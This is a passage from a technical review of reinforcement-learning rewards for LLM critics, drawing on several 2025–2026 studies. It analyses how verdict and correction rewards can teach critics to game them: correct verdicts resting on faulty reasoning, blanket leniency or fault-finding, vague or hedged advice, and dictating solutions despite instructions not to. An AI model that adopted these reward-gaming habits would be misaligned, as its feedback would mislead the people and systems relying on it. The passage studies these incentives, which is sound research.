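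Critiques with correct verdicts can still contain faulty explanations. Yang, Guo and colleagues checked some of the critiques they used for fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had generated these with access to the reference solution, and the researchers had kept only those with correct verdicts. In two samples of 30, human checkers rated the content accurate in 80.0% and 76.7% of cases, and the model DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 83.3% and 80.0%. Roughly one explanation in five was faulty, even with the reference solution available. With samples this small, the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

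The example critique in that paper has a fault of this kind. The problem is to find the minimum number of games 16 teams must play so that, among any three teams, two have already met. The critique correctly rejects the answer 65 and arrives at 56, but its first step applies the condition to the graph of games that have not been played instead of the graph of games that have. A reward based on the verdict is the same with or without that mistake.

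### What a reward on the label can teach

*Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest form of verdict reward. The model reads a programming question and a solution, writes a critique and ends with "True" or "False". It is rewarded when that verdict matches the result of unit tests. These critique tasks make up 20% of the training data. In the other 80%, the model writes programs itself, and its reward is the share of tests they pass.

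The mixture improved the model's own programming. On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of competition problems, the Qwen3-4B version scored 59.0, compared with 56.6 after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data and 54.2 before training. The 2.4-point gain over ordinary reinforcement learning is probably somewhat inflated, because Ruan and colleagues also used this benchmark to pick the best checkpoint. They warn against training on critiques alone, which made the model tend to analyse solutions when it should have been writing them.

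Yang, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics. Training Qwen2.5-7B only on verdicts raised its own average accuracy from 41.6% to 48.3%, while training only on answers raised it to 56.7% and training on both raised it to 59.3%.

A plausible reason for the transfer is that solving a problem is a good way to judge someone else's solution. The critic can work out its own answer and mark the other solution wrong if the two answers differ. This can earn the verdict reward without locating the error, and an actor told only that its answer is wrong has little information for fixing it. The scores in *Critique-Coder* measure the model's own programs, so they don't show whether its critiques would help another programmer.

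In that experiment, Ruan and colleagues labelled a solution "True" if it passed more than 80% of its tests, because some tests ran so slowly that correct programs timed out. A program with a real bug that fails one test in ten is therefore labelled "True". A critique that finds the bug and answers "False" gets a reward of 0, while one that endorses the program uncritically gets 1. Rewarding verdicts therefore also trains the critic on any errors in the labels.

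### Better verdicts and almost no better revisions

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) directly measured the gap between judging and helping. In a preliminary study, they had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B write critiques of mathematics solutions, each with an analysis, a verdict and suggestions for revision. They kept about 10,000 critiques with correct verdicts and fine-tuned two smaller models on them. They then tested these critics on AIME25, the 2025 edition of a difficult American school competition, and let the original model revise its answers using the feedback.

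| Actor | Critic | Verdict accuracy | Actor's accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | None | – | 14.4% |
| | The same model, without training | 51.8% | 14.5% |
| | Fine-tuned | 80.6% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | – | 49.2% |
| | The same model, without training | 71.5% | 52.1% |
| | Fine-tuned | 78.9% | 51.4% |

For the first actor, verdict accuracy rose by almost 29 points and accuracy after revision rose by half a point. For the second, verdicts improved while revisions became slightly worse, though that drop is not reliable. The paper's main results give 50.0% and 51.3% for the same two critics, which reverses their order.

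Tang and colleagues found that some correct verdicts in the critiques rested on flawed or superficial reasoning. The feedback often pointed to where the error was but offered a vague suggestion or repeated what the problem asked for. The Qwen model's critiques were also short, averaging under 500 tokens.

Only 14.4% of the actor's first answers were right. If the test answers had the same mix, a critic that always said "wrong" would have scored about 86%, which is higher than 80.6%. Part of the apparent gain in judgement could therefore come from the critic calling more answers wrong, which would help explain why the revisions barely improved.

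This study used supervised fine-tuning on critiques filtered by verdict, without reinforcement learning. The filter applies the same criterion as a verdict reward, so the study is good evidence of which critiques that criterion accepts, but weaker evidence of what training on the reward does. Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate every word of its examples, including the vague suggestions, whereas reinforcement learning lets the critic find new ways to reach the right verdict. Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone improved revisions in both the later stages of RefCritic and the experiments of Xi and colleagues, so although a verdict reward permits empty advice, it does not always produce it.

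### Paying for the reasons through the revision

Checking each step of a critique is expensive, so Yang, Wang and colleagues estimate its quality from what happens next. The model revises its answer with the critique in hand, $n$ times, and $k$ of the revisions are right. A right verdict earns 0.7 as before. On top of that, every critique earns

$$R_q = \begin{cases} 0.1\,k/n & \text{if the verdict is "right",}\\ 0.7\,k/n & \text{if the verdict is "wrong".}\end{cases}$$

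The bonus for a correct revision is based on the idea that a critique with sound reasons leads to one more often than a critique that reached its verdict by luck. To save compute, training uses only one revision per critique, which gives a noisy estimate of how often the critique leads to a correct revision. A critique that would do so six times in ten gets either the full bonus or none of it.

| First answer | Verdict | Total if the revision is right | Total if the revision is wrong |
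|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "wrong" | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | "right" | 0.1 | 0 |
| Right | "right" | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Right | "wrong" | 0.7 | 0 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the addition improved both verdict accuracy and the model's own answers on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. Both improved whether the model trained on critiques alone or on critiques and answers together. Neither measure counts faulty steps, so the result supports but does not confirm the idea that better reasons earned more reward.

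The table also reveals a side effect. If the critic objects to a right answer and the answer survives the revision, the critic still earns 0.7, only 0.1 less than for endorsing it. False alarms have become cheap. With the example actor from the decision model ($h = 0.2$, $b = 0.3$), and assuming it keeps every endorsed answer, the objection threshold is

$$q^* = \frac{0.1 + 0.7b}{0.8 + 0.7b + 0.7h} = \frac{0.31}{1.15} \approx 0.27,$$

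well below the 0.50 of the plain verdict reward. A reward meant to improve the reasons would thus also train a fault-finding critic. Paying the second part only when the verdict is correct would avoid this. A false alarm would then earn nothing, and the threshold for the same actor would return to about 0.49.

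## Training on corrections: how willing the critic is to object

Looked at closely, the figures from the two main experiments with correction rewards conflict much less than they first seem to. Xi and colleagues found that each correction reward they tried made the critic either too lenient or too fault-finding, while Xie and colleagues trained a critic that repaired more wrong programs and spoiled fewer right ones.

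### Three correction rewards on school arithmetic

In experiments published in October 2025, Xi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B as both actor and critic on GSM8K. They first trained the actor to follow critiques faithfully when revising its answers. They then fine-tuned the critic on critiques that had led to correct revisions, and trained it further by reinforcement learning on $r_{\text{refine}}$, $r_{\Delta}$ or $r_{\text{correction}}$.

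Under $r_{\text{refine}}$ and $r_{\Delta}$, harmful flips became rarer but repairs hardly increased. Under $r_{\text{correction}}$, repairs increased but harmful flips did not become much rarer. Xi and colleagues considered the accuracy after revision unsatisfactory in all three cases.

Each reward also made the critic better at judging one class of answers, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other. This is what happens when a critic changes how often it objects without reading more carefully. Objecting less makes it more accurate on right answers and less accurate on wrong ones, and objecting more does the reverse. Xi and colleagues suggest that the rewards don't take the verdict into account because they depend only on the actor's answers. That could explain why the verdicts didn't improve on both classes, but not why different rewards moved the critic in opposite directions.

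### Comparison with the predicted thresholds

For any actor, the decision model predicts a lower threshold under $r_{\text{correction}}$ than under $r_{\text{refine}}$, and the same threshold under $r_{\Delta}$ and $r_{\text{refine}}$. The results fit both predictions.

Whether $r_{\text{refine}}$ should make this critic lenient depends on $h$, the chance that an objection leads to a repair, and $b$, the chance that it leads to a spoiled answer. Xi and colleagues don't report these, but the plots in their conference version allow a rough estimate. Across all the plotted runs, repairs range from about 8 to 12, flips from 1.8 to 2.6, and accuracy after revision from 77% to 80%. The repair and flip figures must be percentages of *all* answers. If 12 meant 12% of the wrong answers, repairs could add only about four points on the GSM8K test set, where the actor starts at 66%, yet the best critic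 in the paper adds almost ten.

At the midpoints of the ranges, about 71 of every 100 first answers were right. The critic objected to about 7 of these, and the actor spoiled 2.2 of those 7, so $b$ is about 0.31. The critic also objected to about 18 of the 29 wrong answers, and the actor repaired 10 of those 18, so $h$ is about 0.55. The thresholds are then 0.36 under $r_{\text{refine}}$ and 0.10 under $r_{\text{correction}}$. By this estimate, the best critic under $r_{\text{refine}}$ would object even to some answers that are probably right, so it would not be lenient.

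The drift towards leniency still makes sense if changing the critic's overall rate of objection was easier to learn than judging answers better. The effect of such a blanket change on reward depends on whether the average answer's chance of being wrong is above or below the threshold for objecting. Here that chance was 0.29, which is below the threshold of 0.36 for $r_{\text{refine}}$ and above the threshold of 0.10 for $r_{\text{correction}}$. Objecting less often therefore earns more under $r_{\text{refine}}$ and objecting more often earns more under $r_{\text{correction}}$, which matches how the critics changed.

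The estimated threshold for $r_{\text{refine}}$ is not robust, because other values within the plotted ranges would put it below 29%. The estimated threshold for $r_{\text{correction}}$ is below 29% across the plotted ranges.

### A programming critic that did better on both counts

Xie and colleagues published their method, CTRL, in February 2025. The critic and the actor were both Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and the training problems were 18,820 competition tasks with unit tests.

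For the fine-tuning stage, the researchers ran each of the actor's programs on its tests and gave the model a hint based on the results while it wrote an example critique. If the program passed every test, the hint was to give short, positive feedback. If it failed every test, the hint was to ask for a fresh start. If it failed only some, the hint contained an input with the expected and actual outputs, and if it crashed, the error message. The researchers then removed the hints and fine-tuned the critic on the critiques, so that it would learn to write similar ones from the program alone.

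The reinforcement learning stage used $r_{\text{refine}}$, the reward that had made the arithmetic critic lenient. A revised program counted as right only if it passed every test.

The published shares of all CodeContests problems match counts out of 825, the total from five runs on each of 165 test problems. The actor's first program was right in 65 of those cases and wrong in 760.

| Critic | Wrong programs repaired | Right programs spoiled | Accuracy after revision |
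|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88% |
| Untrained | 19 (2.5%) | 15 (23%) | 8.36% |
| Fine-tuned | 29 (3.8%) | 25 (38%) | 8.36% |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 39 (5.1%) | 7 (11%) | 11.76% |
| Untrained, with test results | 32 (4.2%) | 0 | 11.76% |

The fine-tuned critic's feedback turned 3.03% of all programs from correct to incorrect, which is 38% of the programs that were correct at first. Reinforcement learning reduced that share to 11%, and the critic then did as well without test results as the untrained model did with them.

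Reinforcement learning added 28 right programs to the fine-tuned critic's total. The critic spoiled 18 fewer right programs (7, down from 25) but repaired only 10 more wrong ones (39, up from 29), even though wrong programs outnumbered right ones by almost twelve to one. The increase in repairs could easily be chance, especially as the five runs reuse the same problems, but the fall in spoiled programs is much harder to dismiss. The best-supported effect of $r_{\text{refine}}$ in this experiment is therefore the reduction in harmful flips that Xi and colleagues found.

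With a separate critic and a fixed actor, both experiments found fewer harmful changes of answer under a reward that treats all correct final answers equally. This bears on *ReCrit*'s argument that such a reward can't encourage repairs without also encouraging needless changes.

### A shift that the average score hides

Reinforcement learning hardly changed the programming critic's macro F1, the score Xie and colleagues used to measure its verdicts. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, and each F1 score falls when the critic misses members of the class or wrongly assigns others to it. The average was 61.19 for the untrained critic, 68.55 after fine-tuning and 69.10 after reinforcement learning.

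The F1 scores for each class are more informative, but their labels appear to be swapped. The paper's table gives the final critic 93.19 on programs that passed and 45.02 on programs that failed. If only 7.88% of programs pass, an F1 of 93 on that class means that at most about 1% of all verdicts were wrong, so the F1 on failing programs would be above 99. Swapping the labels resolves the contradiction, provided that the critic judged the same first programs as in the revision experiments.

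With the labels swapped, the two scores and the pass rate determine how often each critic objected.

| Critic | Objected to right programs | Objected to wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34% | 81% |
| Fine-tuned | 63% | 96% |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 37% | 90% |

Reinforcement learning made the critic object less often to both correct and incorrect programs. It therefore judged correct programs more accurately and incorrect ones less accurately, as one would expect from Xi and colleagues' lenient critic. Overall verdict accuracy fell from about 92% to 88%, while a critic that always said "incorrect" would have scored 92%.

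In signal detection theory, $d'$ measures how well a judge separates two classes, regardless of where the judge sets its threshold. Guessing gives a $d'$ of zero. The percentages above give about 1.3 for the untrained critic, 1.5 after fine-tuning and 1.6 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore changed the critic's willingness to object far more than its ability to tell right programs from wrong ones.

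The critic's objections also became less harmful. Assuming the actor left endorsed programs unchanged, it broke 61% of the correct programs that the fine-tuned critic objected to, but only 29% after reinforcement learning. Among incorrect programs the critic objected to, the share that the actor repaired rose from 4.0% to 5.7%.

These figures put the threshold under $r_{\text{refine}}$ at about 0.94 at the start of reinforcement learning and 0.84 at the end. The average CodeContests program had a 92% chance of being wrong, so objecting to it did slightly more harm than good at the start but more good than harm by the end. Better feedback had therefore weakened the case for leniency. The rates during training may have been different, because the training problems came from another collection.

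Comparing answers in pairs tests the critic's verdicts in a way that depends less on how readily it objects. Xie and colleagues tested the critic on JudgeBench, which contains pairs of GPT-4o answers on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The critic judged each answer several times, and the answer it called correct more often won. It chose the right answer in 64.3% of pairs, which they describe as competitive with stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Being equally lenient towards both answers does not help a critic on this test, so the result is better evidence of judgement than a single-answer score, although guessing would already give 50%.

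### Explanations for the remaining difference

If the programming critic really did increase repairs as well, one possible explanation is its starting point. After fine-tuning, it objected to 63% of right programs, so it had many bad objections to lose. The arithmetic critics objected to only about 10% of right answers, so a push towards endorsing answers would have removed useful objections sooner. This explanation fits both sets of numbers, but nobody has trained the same critic from both a fault-finding start and a lenient one.

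The example critiques also differed. Those for programming were based on test results, while those for arithmetic came from a small model without test results. Fine-tuning on the test-based critiques did not raise accuracy by itself, which was 8.36% with both the untrained and the fine-tuned critic. Xie and colleagues report no reinforcement learning run without this fine-tuning, so whether it was needed is unknown.

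Model size is the factor closest to having been isolated. Before any training, Xie and colleagues paired critics and actors of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and gave the critics access to test results. The 32-billion pair improved by 50%, while the 7-billion pair got worse by a third. However, the results are very noisy. One extra solved problem changes a result by roughly ten percentage points, and the largest critic made the smallest actor slightly worse. The comparison also doesn't show how a reward changes a critic's habits.

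Xi and colleagues provide a better test in their main experiments. They applied the CTRL approach to mathematics, training Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO and a correction reward, without test-based critiques. The table shows the change from the fine-tuned critic.

| Benchmark | Verdict accuracy, 3B | Verdict accuracy, 7B | Accuracy after revision, 3B | Accuracy after revision, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
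| MATH | +2.8 | +3.8 | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| GSM8K | +0.4 | +4.0 | +1.4 | +2.6 |
| AQuA | +0.2 | +3.0 | +7.1 | +5.5 |

The larger critic's verdicts improved more on all three benchmarks, but revision raised accuracy by about the same amount on average at both sizes. These runs changed the actor's size along with the critic's, and the paper doesn't split their verdicts by class. They weakly support the idea that larger critics learn more about judging when rewarded for corrections. They also show that this reward can help the actor without test-based preparation.

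Finally, a programming critic has few right answers to spoil on CodeContests. Xie and colleagues provide a partial test of whether this matters, because they also ran the same trained critic and actor on MBPP+, where 78% of first programs are right. Compared with the untrained critic, the trained one lowered the flip rate from 4.5% to 1.8%, but it also lowered the repair rate from 15.7% to 11.0%, whereas it had doubled the repair rate on CodeContests. So when most answers are right, the programming critic looks much like the lenient arithmetic critic. The actor's accuracy still rose from 77.83% to 78.84% with the trained critic, while the untrained critic had left it unchanged.

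The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the share of right first answers, because MBPP+ problems are also easier and the critic's training data stayed the same. To isolate it, an experiment would need to keep the problems fixed and vary the mixture of right and wrong first answers during training. The two projects also differed in ways that no experiment separates, including the subject, the special training of the arithmetic actor, and the KL penalty weight (0.01 for arithmetic and 0.001 for programming).

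### Noise from the actor's revision

A correction reward makes it harder for the critic to learn which critiques are good. The actor's output is partly random, so the same critique of the same answer can receive a reward of 1 after one revision and 0 after another. Under a verdict reward, it always receives the same amount.

If half of a critic's possible critiques lead to a right revision 40% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, the reward has a variance of 0.21. Differences in critique quality account for only 0.01 of this, and chance in the revision accounts for the other 0.20. Averaging the reward over five revisions per critique would reduce the variance due to chance to 0.04, so critique quality would account for 20% of the total instead of about 5%. The reward of Yang, Wang and colleagues allows for this averaging, but averaging requires several times as many revisions and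 checks.

Xie and colleagues write the training gradient as a double sum over every possible critique and every possible revision, and state that its variance grows with the number of possible critiques times the number of possible revisions. This is better read as a warning that chance affects both the critique and the revision. It can't be taken literally as a rule for the reward, because a reward of 0 or 1 never has a variance above 0.25.

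The noise also helps explain why PPO's reward predictions were unstable in the programming experiments. Good and bad critiques differ so little in average reward that the network predicting the reward has to learn a small difference from noisy examples. Switching to GRPO removed the prediction errors, but the reward still depended partly on the luck of each revision.

Group comparison may also have favoured learning not to spoil right programs, because the critic learns only from mixed groups, which contain both a success and a failure. At the fine-tuned critic's repair rate of 3.8%, at most 27% of groups of eight critiques of a wrong program would be mixed. At its flip rate of 38%, up to 98% of groups for a right program would be mixed. If every program had the average rate for its kind, right programs would make up 8% of the data but about a quarter of the mixed groups. The actual proportion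 in training could have been quite different, but the calculation helps explain why most of the improvement came from fewer flips.

PPO can still work for critics. Xi and colleagues also ran Retroformer's PPO method on the same three mathematics benchmarks at both model sizes. In all six comparisons of accuracy after revision, PPO beat the fine-tuned critic, and GRPO beat PPO by between 0.1 and 2.4 points. The PPO and GRPO methods differed in more than the algorithm, so the gap between them is only rough evidence of how much accuracy is lost by using PPO.

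### Other actors and repeated rounds

A critic trained with one actor learns a threshold for objecting that suits how that actor responds to objections. Xie and colleagues tested how well their critic transferred by pairing it with GPT-4o, a stronger model not used in its training. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy after one revision.

| Benchmark | No critic | Untrained Qwen critic | GPT-4o as its own critic | Trained critic |
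|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 20.61% | 20.24% | 20.97% | 23.03% |
| LiveCodeBench | 32.32% | 35.36% | 34.82% | 33.39% |
| MBPP+ | 77.67% | 76.67% | 77.41% | 77.83% |

On CodeContests, the trained critic raised GPT-4o's repair rate from 4.4% with the untrained critic to 6.3%, and lowered its flip rate from 19% to 12%. This is notable because the critic is weaker than GPT-4o, and people would like to use critics to supervise models stronger than themselves. On MBPP+, the critic had almost no effect, leading to repairs on 0.53% of all programs and spoiling 0.37%.

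On LiveCodeBench, the critic was less useful to GPT-4o after training. GPT-4o repaired 3.93% of all programs with the untrained critic and 2.14% with the trained one, while harmful flips rose slightly, from 0.89% to 1.07%. The gap in final accuracy is about two problems per run, so it may be chance. Still, much of the average gain across the three benchmarks comes from CodeContests, and a critic may not keep its advantage when the actor changes.

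Reluctance to object is more valuable when revision continues for several rounds, because each round is another chance to break a correct program. With the original Qwen actor on MBPP+, five rounds of revision lowered accuracy from 77.83% to 76.03% with the untrained critic and to 74.60% with GPT-4o as critic. The trained critic, which had trained only on single revisions, raised it to 78.68%. On CodeContests, accuracy with the trained critic reached 16.24% after five rounds, and the share of all programs that went from correct to incorrect was 0.85%, the same as after one round.

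The critics were even more lenient when transferred to mathematics. Xi and colleagues paired their 7-billion-parameter critics with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions from several fields, which the critics had not trained on. The actor was right 21.6% of the time, and the critic trained with CTRL gave correct verdicts 21.3% of the time. Unless it judges worse than chance, a critic can score that low only by approving nearly every answer. The result was almost the same with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the actor. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned critic was nearly as lenient, with verdict accuracies of 24.4% and 23.0% for the two actors, so the correction reward probably didn't cause the leniency, but it didn't remove it either.

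The first actor's accuracy nevertheless rose from 21.6% to 29.0% after revision. If the critic endorsed nearly everything, most of this gain must have come from answers it had endorsed, perhaps because the actor reconsidered them in the extra turn. The larger actor gained only 0.1 points.

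## Training on corrections: vague, hedged and over-prescriptive advice

An actor given a second attempt sometimes corrects its answer regardless of what the critic wrote, and under a correction reward the critic is rewarded for those revisions too. The critic can therefore be rewarded for advice that does little to explain the error.

In the earlier example, where the actor worked out 17 × 6 as 92, a precise critique points to the multiplication. A vague critique asks the actor to check its work and try again. A hedged critique lists several possible faults, such as the multiplication, the subtraction and a misreading of the question, and leaves the actor to find the real one. A fourth critique states that the answer is 98, which is answer leakage. If the actor answers 98 after each of them, all four critiques earn the same reward.

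### How much each kind of advice earns

Suppose that "redo it" repairs 15% of an actor's wrong answers, a precise hint repairs 25% and a dictated solution repairs 40%. Dictation falls well short of 100% because the critic's own solution is often wrong. The table shows the average reward for each kind of advice, and how far it is from the group's mean when the critic writes each kind equally often.

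| Advice | Average reward | Difference from the mean, vague and precise advice only | Difference from the mean, all three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Redo it" | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| Precise hint | 0.25 | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Dictated solution | 0.40 | – | +0.13 |

Vague advice earns some reward here, but precise hints earn more, so a critic that can write precise hints should gradually become more precise. If the critic also dictates solutions, however, the mean reward rises to 0.27, and training makes even precise hints slightly less likely.

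The critic would probably also learn to dictate corrections faster than it would learn to be precise, because each revision either succeeds or fails, which makes small differences in success rate hard to detect. An experimenter would need about 250 revisions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 15% and 25%, but only about 50 of each for 15% and 40%.

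With group comparison, subtracting the actor's success rate when it retries without feedback changes nothing, just like replacing $r_{\text{refine}}$ with $r_{\Delta}$, so vague advice is still rewarded. Training on answers that the actor rarely repairs by itself may work better, because most successes then come from critiques that helped. However, precise hints may also repair fewer of these harder answers.

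### Vague advice

A precise hint can be wrong. Suppose the actor repairs 25% of its wrong answers after a hint that names the real fault, but only 5% after a hint that names a sound step, because it wastes its second attempt on that step. Suppose also that it repairs 15% when the critic only says "redo it". If the critic names the real fault with probability $d$ and a sound step otherwise, its precise hints repair a fraction $0.05 + 0.20d$ of the answers, which is more than 0.15 only when $d$ is above 1/2. A critic rewarded for successful corrections should therefore give vague advice most often where it can tell that an answer is wrong but not why.

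This is still a prediction, because no published experiment seems to have counted vague critiques before and after training on a correction reward. The vague suggestions that Tang and colleagues described came from critics fine-tuned on critiques with correct verdicts. The closest evidence comes from *RL4F*, whose trained critic barely beat a fixed instruction to improve the answer.

There is better evidence on how much an actor gains from just trying again, a gain that a critic can be rewarded for even when its feedback is vague. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen open-weight models of 1 to 120 billion parameters in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, using each model as both actor and critic. They prompted the critics but did not train them. The actor had up to ten attempts at each problem and stopped once it was right. After each failure it received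 either a bare instruction to revise, feedback from the same model, or feedback from another model. The table shows the average gain in accuracy from the first attempt to the tenth, in percentage points.

| Tasks | Instruction to revise | Feedback from the same model | Feedback from the best critic for each actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
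| BBEH Linguini (language puzzles) | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

The bare instruction produced between 43% and 56% of the gain from the best critic. The true share may be a little higher, because the researchers chose the best critic for each actor by its score on the same problems. On Omni-MATH, six of the thirteen actors gained less from their own feedback than from the bare instruction.

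In these retries, the oracle stopped the actor after a right answer, so the actor could not change a right answer to a wrong one. A critic in normal use would not have this help. The gains are also safer to compare than the final accuracies, because the runs differed before any feedback was given. On its first attempt, Gemma 4 31B solved 10.5% of the ARC puzzles in the runs with the bare instruction and 53.3% in the runs with its own feedback.

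A critic's incentive to be vague depends heavily on the actor. On Omni-MATH, GPT-OSS-120B gained 14.3 points from the bare instruction and 15.0 from its best critic, so a critic trained with this actor would earn almost no extra reward for precise advice. On Codeforces, Llama 3.1 8B gained 8.0 points from the bare instruction and 40.6 from its best critic. Across all pairs of models, the choice of actor explained 80% to 96% of the variation in gain, and the choice of critic explained at most 13%. But for a single actor, the best and worst critics still differed by 9 to 16 points in final accuracy on average, so a correction reward can still distinguish better critics from worse ones.

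A second experiment used vague feedback to train the actor rather than the critic. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (October 2026), a 4-billion-parameter teacher trains the actor, Qwen3-1.7B, to solve mathematics problems. When the actor gets a problem wrong, the teacher acts as critic and lists the errors. The actor keeps its solution up to the last listed error and rewrites the rest. It then trains on the rewrite without seeing the critique, while the teacher scores each word using the critique. The table gives the actor's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after one training run of each version.

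| Feedback during the rewrite | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| List of errors and the reference answer | 54.57% |
| List of errors only | 53.72% |
| Generic message to check the reasoning and redo it | 53.11% |
| Reference answer only | 48.67% |
| No critique or rewrite (ordinary distillation) | 50.18% |

The generic message kept about two-thirds of the full feedback's improvement over ordinary distillation. Over three runs each, the generic message averaged 52.87% and the full feedback 54.65%, so specific content did help. But the full feedback included the reference answer. Without the answer, the list of errors beat the generic message by only 0.61 points in a single run, hardly more than the half a point or so by which runs usually vary.

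The generic condition was also less vague than its message, because the critic still chose where the rewrite began. The scores measure what the actor learned from the rewrites, not how many revisions succeeded, and a correction reward would not measure that learning.

### Hedged advice

Suppose the critic assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three steps that might contain the fault. If it names only the most likely step, it is right half the time, and with the repair rates above (25% for the real fault, 5% for a sound step) the actor repairs 15% of its answers. If the critic lists all three steps and the actor picks out the real fault 70% of the time, the repair rate is 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.7 = 19%. Hedging raises the repair rate whenever the actor finds the fault in the list more often than the critic finds it alone, so it should help most when the critic is weak and the actor is capable.

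Hedging does harm when the first answer is right, because every listed fault is then false and may lead the actor to change something. If many first answers are right, this limits hedging under $r_{\text{refine}}$, but much less under $r_{\text{correction}}$, where spoiling a right answer lowers the reward only a little.

No published work seems to have measured whether correction rewards make critics hedge. The distillation experiment did test the effect of longer lists of errors. With the reference answer left out of the feedback, the actor's accuracy after training was 51.56% when the feedback listed one error, 53.31% with up to three and 53.72% with every error the critic found. But these lists were not hedges, because the critic knew the reference answer and was told to list only genuine errors and not to guess. Limiting the number of errors also changed where the rewrite started, because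 the actor always resumed after the last error in the list.

False items appear in such lists even without a reward for hedging. When the same critic worked without the reference answer, a judging model accepted between 73% and 81% of the errors the critic flagged, including errors that followed from earlier ones. A long list is not enough to show hedging, because it may contain several real errors or one real error among several guesses. A cap on the number of suggestions would make hedging harder, but it would also remove useful feedback on solutions with several real errors.

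Xie and colleagues published three example critiques from their programming critic, which contain five, four and two suggestions. The shortest is about a function that should check whether every odd position in a list holds an odd number. The first suggestion correctly identifies the fault, which is that the function also tests the even positions. The second, to use a simpler loop, adds little. Without examples from before training, we can't tell whether the correction reward made the lists longer.

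### Dictated solutions

A critic gets more reward by dictating a solution than by giving a hint when it can solve the problem more often than the actor can after a hint. In most of the experiments described so far, critic and actor start from the same model, so a dictated solution is little more than another attempt by an equally capable solver. The incentive to dictate is greater when a strong critic trains with a weak actor. Such a critic may score well in training but help little with problems it can't solve, where explaining a flaw would be more useful than attempting a solution.

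Cupiał and colleagues measured leakage in prompted critics. They gave a judging model the reference solution, the actor's answer and the critic's feedback, and asked it whether the feedback revealed information that made the problem trivial. With Gemma 4 26B as the actor, at most 5% of the critics' replies leaked such information on Omni-MATH and Linguini. The rates were lowest when the critic had no access to the answer. All the critics had instructions not to reveal the answer, and none had trained on a reward that encouraged revealing it. The results are therefore a useful baseline for untrained critics, but the rate could be much higher after training on corrections.

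If each reply has an independent 5% chance of leaking, an actor that fails nine times and reads nine replies has a 37% chance of seeing at least one leak. In the same paper, when pairs of Gemma 4 models worked on Linguini, showing the critic the reference answer raised the actor's accuracy after ten attempts from 19.5% to 46.3%. Better hints could explain the rise, but leaks could have contributed too.

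Other results from the same experiments suggest that solving the problem is not the main way untrained critics help. If it were, the best solvers should also be the best critics. For a given actor, the correlation between a model's rank as a solver and its rank as a critic averaged 0.21 to 0.53, depending on the task. In 30% to 41% of comparisons, the weaker solver was the better critic.

Helping the actor is also hard to distinguish from dictating the solution. In an ARC exchange that Cupiał and colleagues reproduce, the actor had to arrange four copies of a shape in a cross. Feedback from the critic, GPT-OSS-120B, specified exactly how to rotate the copy in each position, and the actor's next grid was correct. The feedback did not include the grid itself, so it complied with the instruction not to reveal the answer. But it did include the whole rule, which the actor was supposed to discover.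 The audit did not cover the ARC tasks.

Researchers who train critics on corrections have tried to keep them from giving away solutions. Xie and colleagues instructed their critic not to provide direct solutions. Tang and colleagues told theirs not to solve the problem or expose any answer, and used rules to remove from the fine-tuning data critiques that risked leaking the solution. Neither group added a leakage penalty to the reinforcement learning reward or reported how often the finished critic leaked solutions. An instruction in the prompt is weak protection during reinforcement learning, because if critiques that ignore it lead to more correct revisions, training makes such critiques more likely.

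*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* also instructs the critic not to write expressions that evaluate to the answer. The version without the reference answer discards any feedback item that contains the answer, unless the actor had already written it. If the answer is 98, this filter would remove feedback that states 98 but keep feedback that spells out every step except the last.

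Critique length and results with a stronger model give indirect evidence about whether trained critics dictate solutions. Critiques from the critic that Tang and colleagues built on Qwen2.5-14B grew from about 500 tokens to about 3,500 during reinforcement learning. The added length could hold a full solution or a more careful check, and the critic did become good at finding the first wrong step in a solution. Xie and colleagues limited critiques to 768 tokens in training, but many short programs would still fit within that limit. Their critic also helped GPT-4o on CodeContests, where GPT-4o solves more than twice as many problems as the critic's base model. Dictation is a less likely explanation for that gain, though the critic may have solved a few problems that GPT-4o could not.

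The distillation experiment shows why a correct revision can be poor evidence that feedback was useful. An actor that saw only the reference answer during its rewrites ended at 48.67%, below the 50.18% of ordinary distillation. According to the paper, the actor could reach the given answer without correcting its derivation, so it learned to state answers instead of working them out. A correction reward would still have given full credit for every rewrite that ended in the right answer.

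A large enough leakage penalty could remove the incentive to dictate solutions. In the example with repair rates of 25% and 40%, dictation earns 0.15 more reward on average than a precise hint, so the average penalty for dictation must exceed 0.15. If a detector catches only half of the dictated solutions, the penalty per detection must exceed 0.30. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the precise hints, the penalty must exceed 0.375. Such false alarms are likely because precise hints resemble partial solutions, and a large penalty could push the critic back towards vague advice.

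### Larger rewrites and slower programs

Xie and colleagues also found that, on CodeContests, programs changed much more when revised with their trained critic than when the untrained model critiqued its own programs. They standardized the variable names, then scored the similarity between each program and its revision from 0 to 1. The average was 0.313 with the trained critic and 0.482 with the untrained model.

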